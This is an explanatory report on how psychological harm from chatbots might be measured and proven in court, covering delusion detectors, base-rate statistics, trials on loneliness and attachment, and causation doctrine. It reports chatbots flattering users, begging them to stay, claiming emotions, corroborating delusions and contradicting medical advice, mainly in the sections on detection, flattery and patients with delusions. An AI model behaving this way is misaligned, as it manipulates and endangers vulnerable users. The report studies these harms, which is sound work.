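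Delusions are hard to recognise from text alone, even for trained readers. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write messages from imaginary users, some distressed and some also delusional, and asked two raters with clinical psychology training to label them. The raters' labels matched the intended level of distress closely (kappa 0.81) but matched the intended presence of a delusion less well (0.57). Some of the mismatches may have occurred because the language model did not always write a convincing delusion. But real messages can be ambiguous too, since a man who writes that his colleagues are plotting to get rid of him may be right.

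Fiction also makes transcripts harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues had to discard 41 of their 155 transcripts because the users were only acting out stories. Someone who types "I can't live without you" to a chatbot playing a vampire may be in love or may be writing a scene. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, which would help show which patterns in a log go with a real illness.

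### Measuring the chatbot instead of the user

A team at Microsoft, which makes chatbots itself, has tried to avoid the problem by examining only what the chatbot says. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that software cannot detect psychological harm in a single message, because harm builds up over time and depends on the user. Software can detect behaviour that might plausibly lead to harm. They chose eight such behaviours:

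- claiming to be conscious
- claiming human experiences, such as a childhood
- claiming to have a body
- claiming to feel emotions
- asking the user to stay or come back for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than, or a substitute for, human relationships
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping the user to spy on somebody or expose their private information

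To get examples, the researchers sent several commercial chatbots prompts designed to provoke these behaviours and collected 47,062 replies. A language model then labelled each reply for all eight behaviours, voting three times on each, which produced about 374,000 labels. Even with these prompts, only 2.7% of the labels were positive.

In their best detector, a statistical model that takes little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model checks only those. On replies kept back for testing, its precision was 0.86, meaning 86% of its flags were correct, and its recall (sensitivity) was 0.76, meaning it caught 76% of the cases. Both figures are averages over the eight behaviours, and every version of the detector did worst on claims of emotion.

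One person supplied all 2,959 human labels behind these figures, covering 644 replies. The language model agreed with that person 92.4% of the time. But with only one annotator, we can't know how often two careful people would disagree, and if that person misread a definition, the detector would score higher for making the same mistake. The team also chose the test replies to include plenty of positive cases. Precision depends on how common the target is, so the precision of 0.86 does not apply to ordinary traffic.

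The team then tried the detector on 705 real conversations from people with delusion-related chats, where it flagged at least one behaviour in 14.9% of the chatbot's replies. In a sample of ordinary conversations, it flagged no single behaviour in more than 0.2% of replies, which suggests that it seldom raises false alarms there. It did less well on Replika chats, where an estimated 76% of its flags were correct. The language model used alone also flagged claims to have a body in 26.7% of the Replika replies, and most of those replies contained stage directions like those people write in role-play.

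In the delusion-related chats, the behaviours came in clusters. After the chatbot encouraged attachment in one reply, its next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same. Such clusters might eventually serve as a warning sign, but the team acknowledges that it has not shown they predict harm, and warns against using the flags to judge individual users.

In a compensation claim, this detector provides evidence about the product but almost none about the injury. A claimant could use it to show that a companion app begged users to stay thousands of times a day, which would help prove a defect. She would still need a clinician or a scale that measures functioning to show what happened to her. If companies with more flagged replies are shown to have more claims, an insurer might use the rate of flagged replies to compare two chatbot companies, much as a car insurer compares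 drivers by their speeding fines.

### Finding rare cases among millions of users

Anyone who searches for ill users directly runs into the same arithmetic as the Hong Kong anxiety study, but with a much rarer condition. Take 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.07%, or 700, really have psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, which would be impressive for a psychiatric test:

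- true cases flagged: 700 × 0.80 = 560
- false alarms: 999,300 × 0.01 = 9,993
- total flagged: 10,553

About one in 19 flagged people is a true case, and the detector misses another 140 true cases. Its specificity would have to be about 99.94% for half the flags to be correct. OpenAI says in a footnote to its estimates that it has to tolerate some false positives.

A researcher who only wants the total can correct for the errors:

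true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.010553 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.79 = 0.07%, as it should. The correction works only if the specificity is known very precisely. If the researcher believes that it is 99.05% when it is really 99%, the formula gives 0.13%, nearly double the correct figure. If the researcher believes that it is 98.95%, the formula gives 0.007%, a tenth of the correct figure. No one could detect an error this small in the specificity without clinically assessing thousands of healthy users.

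OpenAI's detector can't be as crude as this one. If 0.07% is the share of users it flagged, its specificity must be at least 99.93%, because false alarms cannot exceed the total number of flags. If OpenAI corrected the figure afterwards, the result depends on error rates it has not published. Either way, an outsider can't tell how many of the 0.07% are ill.

A second check by clinicians would help a great deal. Suppose they read the conversations of all 10,553 flagged users, recognise 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. They would confirm 504 true cases and about 500 false ones, so about half of the confirmed users would be ill, compared with one in 19 of those flagged. At 20 minutes per flagged user, the reading would take about 3,500 hours for every million users, and the company would have to show strangers some of its customers' most private writing.

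A court has an easier task than someone screening all users. Claimants come forward with some evidence that they are ill, so a much higher proportion of them are. If half of the people who filled in the PHQ-9 had major depression, 85% of the positive results would be correct, up from 39% in the earlier example. Exaggeration by claimants would lower that figure, so a court would want an interview as well as a score.

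### The best instrument for each kind of harm

| Harm | Best available instrument | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute crisis | Hospital or coroner's records, with the Columbia scale for suicidal thoughts | What happened and when | Self-harm that the person hides leaves no record |
| Delusion or mania | A clinician's semi-structured interview, read alongside the conversation log | A recognised diagnosis, and roughly when the episode began | The log may contain fiction, and "AI psychosis" has no code for counting cases |
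| Dependence and distress | WHODAS 2.0, with hours of use from the company's log | How far daily life has suffered | The person reports their own difficulties, and dependence scales have no accepted threshold |
| Harmful advice | The transcript, with medical records for a bodily injury or an interview and repeated PHQ-9 scores for worsened depression | What the chatbot advised, and how the person's health changed | Few people have a depression score from before the advice |

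## Does using a chatbot cause the harm?

A good interview can show that a user is ill without showing that a chatbot made them ill. Researchers have to compare groups of people to establish general causation, meaning that chatbots can cause a harm. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence of general causation in early 2026. Several large studies have appeared since then, and they provide a fair amount of evidence on loneliness and attachment but very little on psychosis or suicide.

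### Why simple comparisons mislead

Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier than light users. Chatbots may make people lonely, but lonely people may also be more likely to become heavy users. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely and chatbots have no effect on loneliness. If half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others become heavy users, 100 of the 180 heavy users (56%) will be lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 light users (12%).

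A divorce or a lost job could also cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, criticised earlier research on emotional dependence for leaving both explanations open. Much of the literature still does. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, problematic use is correlated with symptoms of mental illness, but a divorce or a lost job could produce that correlation too. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, including r/ChatbotAddiction. People rarely join such a forum to report good experiences, so the posts describe the harm without showing how common it is or what caused it.

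Matching reduces the problem. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) paired Reddit users who had taken up companion apps with users who hadn't but whose earlier posts were similar. The companion users later expressed more distress of several kinds. But researchers can only match people on what they can see, and someone whose marriage was failing may never have mentioned it on Reddit.

Case reports have no comparison group. Each year, roughly one person in 4,000 develops a psychotic disorder for the first time. At that rate, about 225,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would do so every year even if the chatbot were harmless. Psychiatrists are therefore bound to see many patients who became psychotic while using it.

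### What the randomised trials found

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so lonely people end up in every group in similar numbers. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a trial of this kind for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The nine groups combined three ways of chatting (typing, talking to a neutral voice or talking to a more expressive one) with three choices of topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked). On average, people finished the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so either change could be due to something else, such as the time of year.

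People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. However, participants chose how long to chat, so randomisation does not rule out other causes of these differences. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week, for example, would probably have chatted more and felt lonelier because of the breakup. Use in the trial was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day with a maximum of about 28, while the companion app user in earlier sections spends about five hours a day.

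Text users scored 0.07 to 0.11 points higher than voice users on a five-point dependence scale, after an adjustment for time spent chatting. But the voices made people chat for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 4.4 by text). Adjusting for chatting time, which the treatment changed, can therefore bias the comparison even though users were assigned to voice or text at random.

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), also analyzes ordinary ChatGPT use outside the trial. Most people used it neutrally or for tasks, while a small group of very heavy users often had emotional conversations. The heaviest users, roughly the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence. Any harm is therefore probably concentrated in a few people, although these data can't show whether heavy use or dependence came first.

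In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to have their access to AI assistants blocked for either 14 days or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. That group also saw more people in person and was still less lonely two weeks after the block ended. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

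This is probably the best evidence that ordinary use makes people a little lonelier, but it is fragile. The trial was designed to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the one it found, and estimates of small effects that only just reach statistical significance are often too large. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Participants also knew which group they were in. All had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that the people most attached to a chatbot might well have refused.

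Companion apps have had less testing against a group without AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers had 183 people either talk to Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. Participants' loneliness and relationships were no better or worse with Replika than with the games, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and the games were more habit-forming. But people assigned to a companion may react differently from people who seek one out.

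### Attachment

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how a chatbot's manner affects its users. They made five versions of a model, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Emotional health was the same with the warm and cold versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05). But people grew more attached to the warm versions, and their sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

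Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction. Compared with the cold versions, the warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics.

The "one in 23" figure depends on how each person's ratings drifted over four weeks, and no clinician examined anyone. It isn't an addiction rate, though a lawyer could easily present it as one. The figure also compares a warm chatbot with a cold one, so a court couldn't use it to determine what would have happened to somebody with no chatbot. It would be more useful to a claimant who argued that the company could have chosen a safer design.

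These trials lasted a month at most. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Through this continued use, heavier early use was linked to slightly lower well-being, by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra use. Early use had no significant direct link with later well-being.

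The researchers suggest that companions displace human company, because heavier users spent less time with other people. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so they can't tell which changed first. Also, 63% of participants dropped out, and the heaviest users were less likely to return, so the study may have missed the people most important to its findings.

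### Flattery and advice

In many of the lawsuits, plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 1,364 Americans discuss personal problems every other day for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people, but became almost as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had labelled that measure exploratory in advance, so another team should repeat the test.

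When 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received flattering replies about a conflict were less willing to repair it, trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to return. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person more. Flattery may therefore change people's intentions without changing whom they blame.

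When a chatbot gives harmful advice, the uncertain step is whether people act on it. If they do, existing medical knowledge often explains the resulting harm. Doctors already know, for example, that stopping epilepsy medicine can cause fatal seizures. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications, but this is only slightly reassuring because chatbots are good at writing plausible ones. In the three-week trial, people reported stronger intentions to act on the flattering chatbot's advice. None of these studies traced anyone from receiving advice to being injured.

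### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

Companies sometimes change a companion chatbot for all its users on the same day, which creates what researchers call a natural experiment. Since the users don't choose the date, their earlier troubles are unlikely to explain a sudden rise in distress afterward.

In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users began to answer "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. De Freitas and colleagues compared users' posts from before and after the change and found more mourning and worse mental health afterward. In March, the company restored the feature for people who had signed up before February.

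Something similar happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT known for its warmth, and brought it back for paying users within days. Lai (*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026) analysed 1,482 protest posts from 381 accounts and found that about 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something close to one. These accounts are a tiny, vocal fraction of ChatGPT's users, and Lai points out that people may exaggerate grief for a public audience. OpenAI later scheduled developers' access to the model to end in February 2026 (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026).

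*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of such events, covers 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms. It compares what users wrote on Reddit with a prediction of what they would have written without the change or shutdown, based on earlier posts and posts from unrelated forums. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal feeling and grief rose immediately, and rose more when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship.

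The 30 events probably give an exaggerated picture of a typical change, because Do and colleagues included a change only if it drew a documented negative reaction or cut off users' access completely. They also measured whole forums, so some of the rise could come from upset people who had not been posting before.

Still, the timing is good evidence that withdrawing a companion distresses some users. It does not show that the companion had been harming them, because people also grieve for friends who were good for them. A claimant could use this evidence to sue over an abrupt shutdown, and a company could use it to explain why it did not remove a risky feature sooner.

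### Patients with delusions

Bergson and colleagues, the Nashville team that searched psychiatric notes, judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 cases. It had become the subject of the delusion in six, and had apparently set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI in ordinary ways, such as looking up recipes. People may be especially vulnerable early in an illness, or clinicians may question new patients more closely about recent habits. Twenty-four of the cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The model's flattering responses could explain that, and so could growth in the number of chatbot users.

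Bergson and colleagues can't calculate a relative risk from the records, meaning the rate of harm among users divided by the rate among comparable non-users. They would need to know how many of the 215,712 patients used chatbots without getting worse, which clinicians rarely write down.

Individual case reports offer more detail, and some suggest the chatbot was not the original cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but it attributes the episode to drugs. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had already been diagnosed with psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. Chatbots may have prolonged both illnesses, and a court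 could compensate someone for that, as the High Court compensated the Metropolitan Police detective whose managers made her condition worse.

Collecting more reports of this sort doesn't remove the weakness. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an expert letter and a review article as "cases" alongside patients, and the letter doesn't measure how much anyone used a chatbot. The reports can suggest how a chatbot might feed a delusion, as *The Parallel Consultation* puts it, but can't establish that it does.

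### Benefits, and what an average can hide

The evidence that chatbots help people is in some ways better than the evidence that they harm people. In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points among people with access and 2.6 points among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, so the trial is weak evidence about unsupervised companion apps. People on a waiting list also know that they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look better.

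Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, reported benefits for American students from a well-being app called Flourish. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. Some other evidence is weaker. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Psychology* mentions that users of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, were satisfied with it, but people can be satisfied without getting better. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. That claim has the same weakness as a case report of harm, because nobody knows what would have happened to those students without Replika.

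If chatbots help many people slightly and harm a few people badly, the average effect in a trial can be zero. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. Suppose the warm chatbot had made one user in 50 worse by a full standard deviation, roughly the gap between mild and moderate anxiety, and left the other 49 unchanged. The average would have moved by 0.02 standard deviations, well within the margin of error.

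A regulator deciding whether to allow a product can weigh the 49 users it helped against the one it harmed. A court hearing the harmed user's claim can't reduce the award on the grounds that the chatbot helped other people, and the company's insurer pays that claim in full.

### Why 1,000 people are too few

Trials of about 1,000 people can detect modest changes in common problems such as loneliness, but they are almost useless for psychosis. If 500 people used a chatbot for a year, 500 did not, and the chatbot doubled the usual yearly risk of one in 4,000, the expected number of new cases would be 500 ÷ 4,000 = 0.125 without the chatbot and 0.25 with it. There would be a 69% chance that neither group had a new case.

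Finding no cases would not rule out a large increase in risk either. If none of 500 users becomes psychotic, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 500, by a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. That is about 24 times the usual rate.

For rare outcomes, this formula gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold:

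people per group = 7.84 × (rate 1 + rate 2) ÷ (rate 2 − rate 1)²

To detect a doubling of the yearly rate from 0.00025 to 0.0005, a trial would need to follow about 94,000 people per group, or 188,000 in total, for a year. If the chatbot raised the risk by half instead, each group would need about 314,000 people. A four-week trial would need 13 times as many people as a year-long one, because participants would have a thirteenth of the time in which to fall ill.

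A case-control study needs far fewer people because it starts with the patients. Researchers would match people who have had a first episode of psychosis with similar healthy people and compare their earlier chatbot use. If one healthy person in ten is a heavy user and heavy use doubles the odds of psychosis, about 280 patients and 280 healthy people would be enough. Doctors used this design to link smoking with lung cancer in 1950. But psychosis often builds up over months of poor sleep and withdrawal, which could themselves lead to heavy chatbot use. Researchers would therefore need to use the dates in conversation logs to count only chatbot use from before the first symptoms.

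Suicide is rarer still, killing about one American in 7,000 each year. A chatbot company could study it by releasing a safer version to a random selection of users first. To detect a one-fifth fall in suicides, it would need about 2.5 million people in each group. The two groups together would be less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but no university could recruit that many people. The company would also have to link its accounts to death records, so it would need a trusted outside body to handle the data.

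### How strong the evidence is for each kind of harm

Medical guideline panels often grade evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, depending on how likely further research is to change the conclusion. On that scale, the evidence for general causation looks roughly like this:

| Harm | Grade | Main reason | Study that would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute crisis | Very low | The trials did not measure self-harm or suicide, and the best data are forum posts | A randomised release of a safer version to millions of users, linked to hospital and death records |
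| Delusion or mania | Very low for starting an illness, low for worsening one | Case reports and hospital notes, with no count of unharmed users | A case-control study using logs from before the first symptoms |
| Dependence and distress | Moderate for attachment, low for loneliness and for lasting damage to daily life | Randomised trials found small effects over a few weeks, mostly in light users | A year-long trial that helps heavy users of companion apps to cut down and measures how well they function |
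| Harmful advice | Moderate that people act on it, and high that they are injured when medicine already knows the act is dangerous | Experiments rely on what people say they did or intend to do | A trial comparing an ordinary chatbot with one that refers people to a doctor sooner, using medical records to see when they sought care |

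## What happens when causation cannot be proved for one person?

Even a study of a million users would show only how many extra people became ill. A court has to decide whether the chatbot caused the plaintiff's illness, a question lawyers call specific causation. This is especially hard to answer for somebody like the Californian with bipolar disorder, who could have had an episode that year without a chatbot.

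### What would have happened otherwise

English and American courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's wrong. In Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital (1969), a doctor failed to examine a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The doctor was careless, but the widow lost because her husband would have died even with treatment.

The test is vague until someone specifies the alternative to compare against. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of a woman who takes two aspirins for a headache but might otherwise have taken three, or none, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. Without her companion app, our 26-year-old user might have joined a choir, or spent the same evenings on another company's app. If she claims that the design was defective, the natural comparison is the same app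 without the defect, so she doesn't have to prove that she would have been better off with no chatbot at all.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough alone. If two careless people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house, each can say that the house would have burned anyway. California instead asks jurors whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. In ordinary cases, conduct that made no difference to the outcome still doesn't count, so the two tests usually give the same answer in principle. But a juror who thinks that several things went wrong at once will probably find "substantial factor" easier to accept. Yuan (2026) reported in *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health* that, according to K.G.M.'s lawyers, ten of the twelve jurors in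 her case sided with her.

### Users who were already vulnerable

Defendants are liable for the full injury they cause, even when the victim was unusually vulnerable. Someone who carelessly knocks a person with an unusually thin skull is liable for the whole fracture, even if the same knock would only have bruised anybody else.

The rule also applies to mental illness. In Steinhauser v. Hertz Corporation (1970), a 14-year-old girl was physically unhurt in a car collision but soon developed schizophrenia. The jury found against her, but a federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the jurors had not properly considered whether the collision had triggered an illness she was already prone to. The court added that the defendants could try to reduce her damages by showing that she might have developed schizophrenia anyway.

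Showing that a user was fragile therefore does little to help a chatbot company avoid liability, but it may substantially reduce the damages. In Hatton v Sutherland (2002), a group of cases about stress at work, England's Court of Appeal said that damages should reflect the chance that the claimant would have broken down anyway. If a judge would award £16,465 for depression, the middle of the English moderate bracket, but sees a 40% chance that the claimant would have had it anyway, the award falls to about £9,900.

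If the claimant was already ill, the defendant pays only for making the illness worse. In BAE Systems v Konczak (2017), the Court of Appeal told judges to look for a sensible way of dividing a psychiatric injury between its causes, even a rough one. But in some American states, the defendant must pay for everything if the jury can't separate the old illness from the new.

### The doubled-risk rule

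Courts face a similar problem when a chemical causes a cancer that people also get without exposure to it. Some judges use population evidence to estimate the probability that the chemical caused an individual claimant's cancer.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot for a year, and 250 of them would have become psychotic for the first time anyway. If the chatbot's relative risk is 1.5, 375 of them become psychotic, of whom 125 are extra cases. Nobody can tell which patients are the extra ones, so the chance that the chatbot caused any one patient's illness is 125 ÷ 375, or 33%. In general, for every case expected without the exposure there are RR cases with it, and RR − 1 of those are extra:

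probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

| Relative risk | Cases among a million users | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 300 | 50 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 375 | 125 | 33% |
| 2 | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 3 | 750 | 500 | 67% |

A relative risk above 2 makes it more likely than not that the exposure caused the illness. A federal judge used this reasoning in Cook v. United States (1982), a case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disease, after a swine flu vaccination. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, compiled by a lawyer who defends companies, lists this case and many others.

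Judges disagree about whether a claimant must show a doubled risk. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the manual that US federal judges use for scientific evidence, describes courts that require a doubled risk and courts that accept less if other evidence supports causation. In Seltsam v McGuiness, the chief justice of New South Wales held that population evidence can be enough on its own, but that a weak association will almost certainly need support, according to *Causality and Association* (2007). South Korea's Supreme Court is stricter about illnesses with many possible causes, which include almost every mental disorder. It held that a correlation does not by itself show that a risk factor caused one person's illness, as *Epidemiological evidence in law* explains.

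An average risk can also be wrong for an individual claimant. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 is the average of a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. The probability of causation is 80% in the small group and 9% in the large one. If the small group were people who talk to a companion for hours every night, a light user would lose, and a heavy user could win only if researchers had reported the two groups separately.

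Claimants can improve their odds by ruling out other causes. Suppose inherited risk causes half of the 250 expected cases and a claimant shows that she has none. That leaves 125 expected cases to compare with the 125 extra ones, which raises the probability of causation in her case from 33% to 50%. Ruling out one more cause would take her past the threshold.

### Hastened and worsened illness

The formula has a serious flaw because it tends to give too low a figure. The epidemiologists Greenland and James Robins pointed out that an exposure can make people ill sooner as well as making extra people ill. Courts accept both as causes, as Höfler (2005) explains in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, but the formula mainly counts the extra people. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) wrote that treating this fraction, without qualification,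 as the probability of causation is one of the most common errors by expert witnesses.

Suppose 60 of 100 people with bipolar disorder relapse within five years whether or not they use a chatbot, but the chatbot brings 30 of those relapses forward by a year. The five-year relative risk is 1, so the formula gives a probability of causation of zero, even though the chatbot hastened half of the relapses. Counting relapses also misses the harm when an episode lasts sixteen weeks instead of six. Most known cases may be of this type, since the Nashville psychiatrists judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 patients.

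The formula also goes wrong if a chatbot protects some people. Suppose it prevents 100 of the 250 expected cases of psychosis and causes 200 new ones. There are now 350 cases, so the relative risk is 1.4 and the formula gives 29% as the share the chatbot caused. The chatbot actually caused 200 of the 350 cases, or 57%, so every patient would lose a case that complete evidence would support.

Dawid and colleagues prove that, without confounding, the lowest value the probability of causation can take is (RR − 1) ÷ RR, where RR is the relative risk. In their example, 30% of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12% without it. The formula gives 60%, but the data are consistent with any probability from 60% to 100%. A relative risk above 2 can therefore help a claimant, but one below 2 does not show that she should lose. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) also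 makes this point.

Schachtman Law replies that these objections may be true, but that the claimant has the burden of proof and researchers can study the relevant subgroup. That is a fair answer in litigation over a drug with twenty years of data, but nobody has a relative risk of psychosis for any group of chatbot users.

Claimants who argue that a defendant hastened their illness also receive smaller awards. Green and colleagues note that a defendant who hastens back pain that would have developed anyway owes less than one who causes a lifetime of it. The health economists' method gives about £6,600 for ten extra weeks of mania, based on the UK Treasury's value for a year of healthy life.

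### Which experts a jury may hear

A judge decides whether a scientific opinion is reliable enough for jurors to hear. California judges exclude an opinion if it is speculative or does not follow from the material it relies on, but they may not choose between competing experts. In Garner v. BNSF Railway (2024), for example, a man blamed diesel exhaust for his father's lymphoma. The trial judge excluded his experts because no study had linked the two. The appeal court reversed, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose because the research is unfinished. In Onglyza Product Cases (2023), about a diabetes drug, an expert relied on one trial, admitted that its result could have been chance, and ignored human studies that found no link. The appeal court agreed that he should not testify.

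Judge Carolyn Kuhl applied these precedents to eleven experts in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) and let ten of them testify (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). The companies had objected that the experts could not separate the effect of an app's design from the effect of what other users posted. Kuhl answered that an expert on general causation only has to show that the design can cause harm, and that other experts and the jury should separate the causes in one person's life. She compared this to a case in which a fired employee becomes too depressed to leave home while also going through a divorce.

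The companies objected that the psychologist Gary Goldfield had analysed many mental harms together, citing a federal ruling that excluded experts who had grouped autism with attention deficit disorder in lawsuits over a painkiller. Kuhl admitted Goldfield's analysis, partly because the young claimants allege a wide range of harms. Chatbot claimants would be unwise to count on the same treatment, because the trials showing that warm chatbots increase attachment don't support an opinion that chatbots cause psychosis.

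Kuhl also noted that juries can award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. At a hearing in October 2025, a lawyer for the companies argued that only an expert can identify the medical cause of an injury. Bloomberg's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* reports that Kuhl asked in reply how the law could distinguish a distressed person who sees a doctor from one who doesn't. Our companion app user has not seen a doctor, so she would benefit if other judges shared Kuhl's doubts.

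The companies can still argue to jurors that something else caused the harm. In April 2026 Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of alternative causes such as sexual assault, according to the Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). A claimant who blames a chatbot should expect questions about past trauma.

Federal judges apply a different rule, which since 2023 has stated explicitly that the side calling an expert must show that the opinion is probably reliable. Even so, the judge in the federal social media cases admitted much of the claimants' testimony on general causation. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), an article by defence lawyers, criticises her for leaving questions of reliability to the jury. She also excluded three opinions from two of the companies' experts, so the companies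 could not present expert testimony that social media is harmless to children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026).

An expert who blames a chatbot for psychosis could cite case reports, hospital notes and a plausible account of how flattery reinforces a delusion. A California judge following Garner might admit that opinion, while a federal judge could easily exclude it. An insurer's expected cost for the same injury would then depend heavily on where the claimant sued.

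### Chat logs as evidence

Workers who sue over asbestos often have to reconstruct their exposure from memories of a factory that closed decades ago, but a chatbot log records the time and wording of every message. It can show how many hours a person spent chatting, whether a delusion appeared first in the user's messages or the chatbot's, and whether the company had warning of a suicide.

We cannot tell from the log what the user would have done without the chatbot. Lawyers could feed the same messages into a safer version and compare the replies, which would be good evidence that the company could have done better. But the user wrote each message in response to the chatbot's previous reply, so after the first changed reply we can no longer tell from the real conversation what he would have typed, let alone whether he would have slept, seen a doctor or lived.

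Investigators of medical injuries sometimes compare the risk from the suspected cause with the risk from everything else. *Medicolegal Causation Investigation of Bacterial Endocarditis Associated with an Oral Surgery Practice* did this for a patient who developed a heart infection after dental surgery. The first risk was easy to calculate, because 14 of the practice's 3,756 patients that year, or 0.37%, had developed the infection. A similar calculation for a chatbot would require the share of people who become psychotic after conversations like the claimant's. Only the chatbot companies hold enough conversations to calculate that share, and they would have to link the conversations to medical records.

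Chat logs can also hurt claimants. Masnick and Bode, whose website Techdirt criticizes the social media lawsuits, describe a teenager, R.K.C., who asked ChatGPT what his father meant by saying that the case would make him a million dollars. R.K.C. dropped the case after he had to disclose the conversation.

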